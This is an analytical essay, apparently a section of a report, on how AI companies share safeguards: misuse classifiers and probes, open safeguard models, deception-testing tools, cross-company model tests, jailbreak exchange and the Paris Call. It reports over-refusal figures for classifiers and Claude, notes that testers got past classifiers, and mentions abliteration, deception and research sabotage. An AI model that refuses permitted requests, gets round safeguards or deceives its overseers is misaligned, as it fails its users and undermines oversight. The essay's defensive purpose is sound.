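Techniques have spread anyway through open research. RLHF is public, and anyone can download Inspect, the British government's software for testing AI models. Researchers in the United States and China write more papers together than researchers in any other two countries, including on AI safety, although Americans do most of their safety research without foreign co-authors. Chinese developers can therefore learn the general idea of most safeguards without a government deciding to share them, as Soviet engineers could learn about nuclear weapon locks from a magazine.

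Published work on AI safeguards omits some details, such as the examples that a company uses to train its classifier or the attacks that have beaten it. Companies hold most of this knowledge, so a government that wanted to share it with a rival state would first have to persuade them to hand it over.

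## What AI developers share with their competitors

AI companies publish many of their safety methods and give away some of their testing tools. They also send each other private reports of attacks on their models. They rarely hand over the finished safeguards that run on their own products, though in May 2026 OpenAI adopted a watermark from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

### Published methods

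The best-documented example is the misuse classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version. Anthropic wrote rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, generated large numbers of artificial examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on them. Outsiders whom Anthropic challenged to break the system found one attack that worked across many questions. According to Anthropic, the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 percent and made its model Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

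A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a design that needed 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation. A probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness, but no single attack that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

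Anyone can read the paper and build a similar system, but a competitor would have to train its own classifiers. This is because Anthropic made the larger one from a closed Claude model, and a probe trained on one model's activity does not work on another model.

The same month, Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing types of probe did badly on very long inputs, and the researchers designed better ones. A probe backed up by a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google used the findings when it put probes into Gemini, its main AI model. The probes did little against attackers who adapt to them.

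Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on probes and use one of its designs as a baseline, which is fairly good evidence that published work helped a competitor. It is harder to say who deserves credit for the two-stage arrangement, because OpenAI has a similar one and engineers were putting filters that need little computation in front of more demanding ones long before chatbots existed. Soviet engineers may likewise have thought of nuclear locks themselves, but there are no citations to check in their case.

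Company safety policies, which set out how a developer will test for severe risks and respond to them, have also spread. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve is Chinese. Imitation only partly explains the spread, since sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. A document is also easier to copy than numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller policies sometimes lacked these.

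### Tools and finished safeguards

In October 2025 OpenAI released two safeguard models that anyone may download, modify and use. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model judges whether the text breaks the policy and gives its reasoning. A small company can change its policy by editing a paragraph, whereas with an ordinary classifier it would have to collect thousands of labeled examples and retrain. OpenAI has since added ready-made policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

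OpenAI released open models based on Safety Reasoner, its internal tool, but kept the tool itself. The open models did slightly better than Safety Reasoner on one public test, by a margin that could be due to chance, and slightly worse on another. So the version OpenAI released does not seem much worse than the one it kept. But OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the open models are slow and expensive to run on everything. For some of its own launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16 percent of total computing to safety reasoning, which few small developers could afford.

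ROOST, a nonprofit that worked on the release, calls the models a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. This also means OpenAI can't recall them if someone finds a serious flaw.

Anthropic's main free tool is Petri, which tests models for tendencies such as deception. One AI model puts the model being tested through simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. The British government's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, saying it wanted people to see the results as neutral. A competitor might otherwise suspect that the test favored Claude. Petri finds problems but does not fix them, so it is more like a weapons inspection than a lock on a weapon.

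Anthropic also built a classifier with NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, to detect people who want help with nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff tested Claude for a year and then provided a list of warning signs, written so that the company could lawfully see it. Anthropic could not show NNSA its users' conversations, so the two tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial ones. It caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous examples and raised no false alarms.

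In real use, the classifier did raise some false alarms, by flagging conversations about news from the Middle East. This was unsurprising, because if 200 of the test conversations were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 1.5 percent of such conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers, who could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The classified information stays with the government, and a Chinese company is unlikely to get NNSA's help.

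OpenAI's use of SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, is the clearest case of a company adopting a competitor's safeguard. OpenAI puts the watermark into the images its products generate and also attaches a signed label, which a screenshot is enough to remove. The watermark makes deceptive images easier to detect but doesn't stop anyone from making them. The companies' interests align unusually well here because a shared watermark lets one tool recognize images from both. The main limit, which The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out, is that OpenAI's measures cover only its own products.

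### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reports that both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public interface, so it did not need their weights. Sandia and its Russian partner had similarly tested each other's warhead container alarms by looking for faults from outside.

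OpenAI found the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. Anthropic found o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better.

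It is unclear how much the exercise changed. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the reports came out. Outside confirmation is still worth having, but two companies that expect to test each other again have a reason to be polite that independent testers don't have.

### Private reports of attacks

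The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

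About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all of these. They had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking whose answers can be used for good or harm. The Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to publish, but it plans to try sharing information with non-member AI companies.

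The update says the exchange has helped members make their models safer but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members send each other reports. The Forum could publish the typical time between one company's report and another company's fix without revealing anything about the attack.

### Why help a competitor?

An AI company may benefit from a competitor's safeguards for much the same reason that a state may benefit from the locks on a rival's nuclear weapons. If someone uses one company's model to help make a biological weapon, the victims could be anyone, and governments might respond by restricting the whole industry.

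Attackers can also choose which model to use. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models. Four block 99 percent of dangerous requests and the fifth blocks 50 percent. An attacker who tries all five will soon end up using the fifth. Raising the best four to 99.9 percent would barely slow him down, while raising the fifth to 99 percent would help a lot. Help is therefore most valuable when it goes to the developers with the weakest safeguards, which are often small companies without safety staff. These companies can use OpenAI's free models and policies, whereas the Forum's exchange so far mostly connects large companies that already have safety teams.

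One objection is that publication helps attackers. Cunningham and colleagues described, in general terms, how testers had got past the older classifiers, which could have exposed any company still using that design. However, the same paper described the remedy, and companies need to know about a weakness before they can fix it. It seems sensible to report new weaknesses privately and publish them once a fix exists. A finished classifier is riskier to release than a method because attackers can practice on their own copy. Each user of OpenAI's open models can at least keep its policy secret, like the code to a lock, though a policy is much easier to guess than a twelve-digit code.

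Safeguards can also be a commercial advantage. With 10 million harmless requests a day, a service would refuse 38,000 at a refusal rate of 0.38 percent but only 5,000 at 0.05 percent, a difference customers would notice. Anthropic published the better method anyway. It may have valued the wider benefit, or expected to stay ahead because it kept the trained classifiers private. Companies seem most willing to share what they lose least by sharing, which leaves out much of what a small developer would need.

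Making safeguards cheaper probably reduces harm on balance, although it may also speed up deployment, which is the AI version of the readiness effect. OpenAI calls Safety Reasoner "a key tool for iterative deployment". It often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so safeguards do influence how it releases models. But competition already pushes companies to release quickly, and most would probably do so even without a competitor's help. A safeguard that adds almost a quarter to computing costs also gives a struggling company a strong reason to skip it.

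Competition law restricts some kinds of cooperation much more than others. It generally forbids competitors to fix prices or agree to limit supply, and sharing a warning about a jailbreak does neither. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. An agreement that no company will release a model until it passes a common test is legally riskier, because it would keep products off the market, even if the purpose is safety. A group of large companies that kept important safety information from smaller ones might also face complaints. The Frontier Model Forum says its system ensures antitrust compliance, and in a 2026 brief it called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. The law has evidently not stopped the Forum's members from exchanging reports, but it may make their lawyers cautious.

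### Models that anyone can download

Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, have released many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whether a safeguard works on such a model depends largely on who runs it. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight companies, including these three, test their models.

A DeepSeek model might run on DeepSeek's servers, at an American cloud company, or on someone's own computer. DeepSeek and the cloud company can both guard it with a classifier. Open weights make this easier because they let a company use a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Customers of a closed model can't see that activity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 calculations for each word or word fragment,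 compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. An American cloud company could therefore use Anthropic's published method to guard a Chinese model without asking the developer for anything.

The stranger can simply leave the classifier out. Other safeguards last longer in a downloaded copy:

| Safeguard | When a company runs the model for others | When a user runs a downloaded copy |
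|---|---|---|
| Classifier or probe | Works if the company installs it | The user can leave it out |
| Training the model to refuse | Works, imperfectly | Comes with the copy, but the user can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Works, unless the model can look the material up | Harder to undo, because the user has to supply the missing knowledge |
| Watermark | Works on that company's output | The user may be able to switch it off |
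| Safety tests before release | Can delay or prevent a release | Just as useful, because they come before the download |
| Reports of new attacks | The company can fix the model or close accounts | Old copies stay unfixed, though later versions may improve |

A developer who discovers a serious danger in an open model after release can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but can't make them. Developers of open models therefore gain most from help that arrives before release, such as tests and methods for choosing training data. Chinese developers can already use Petri, an open-source tool for testing models, without anyone's permission.

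Open models weaken the case for sharing among companies with closed models. If the fifth company in the earlier example had released its weights, a better classifier would not stop an attacker who ran his own copy of the model. The other companies' safeguards would still protect against dangerous abilities that open models lack. If open models match each new ability after six months, that protection lasts about six months, unless the developers of open models adopt safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded.

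### The Paris Call

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes several promises about sharing:

- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They will also support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
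- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools.
- They commit to information sharing and early warning. They "recognize the value" of timely reports about serious cyberattacks and AI control failures, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

The repository comes closest to sharing safeguards, though it would hold more tests than protections. The wording on outside testing lets a developer decide that a test is not appropriate. The signatories do not say which incidents they must report, or how soon.

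Developers also promise that they will be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it no longer refuses requests, but do not commit to any particular remedy.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch version also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It omits Sakana AI, which the Canadian version included, and adds verification to the areas that need immediate results.

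Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. It sets no common limits on acceptable risk, no deadlines and no penalties. It also does not mention competition law, which could matter if the signatories try to make a shared standard a condition for releasing models.

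Google and Meta did not sign the Call, but both already exchange reports through the Frontier Model Forum, so their absence matters less for alerts than for outside testing. The Call also includes companies outside the Forum, such as Mistral AI and Cohere. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the Call. If an American company discovered a serious problem in a Chinese open model, it could write to the developer, publish a warning, or ask Washington to use the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September.
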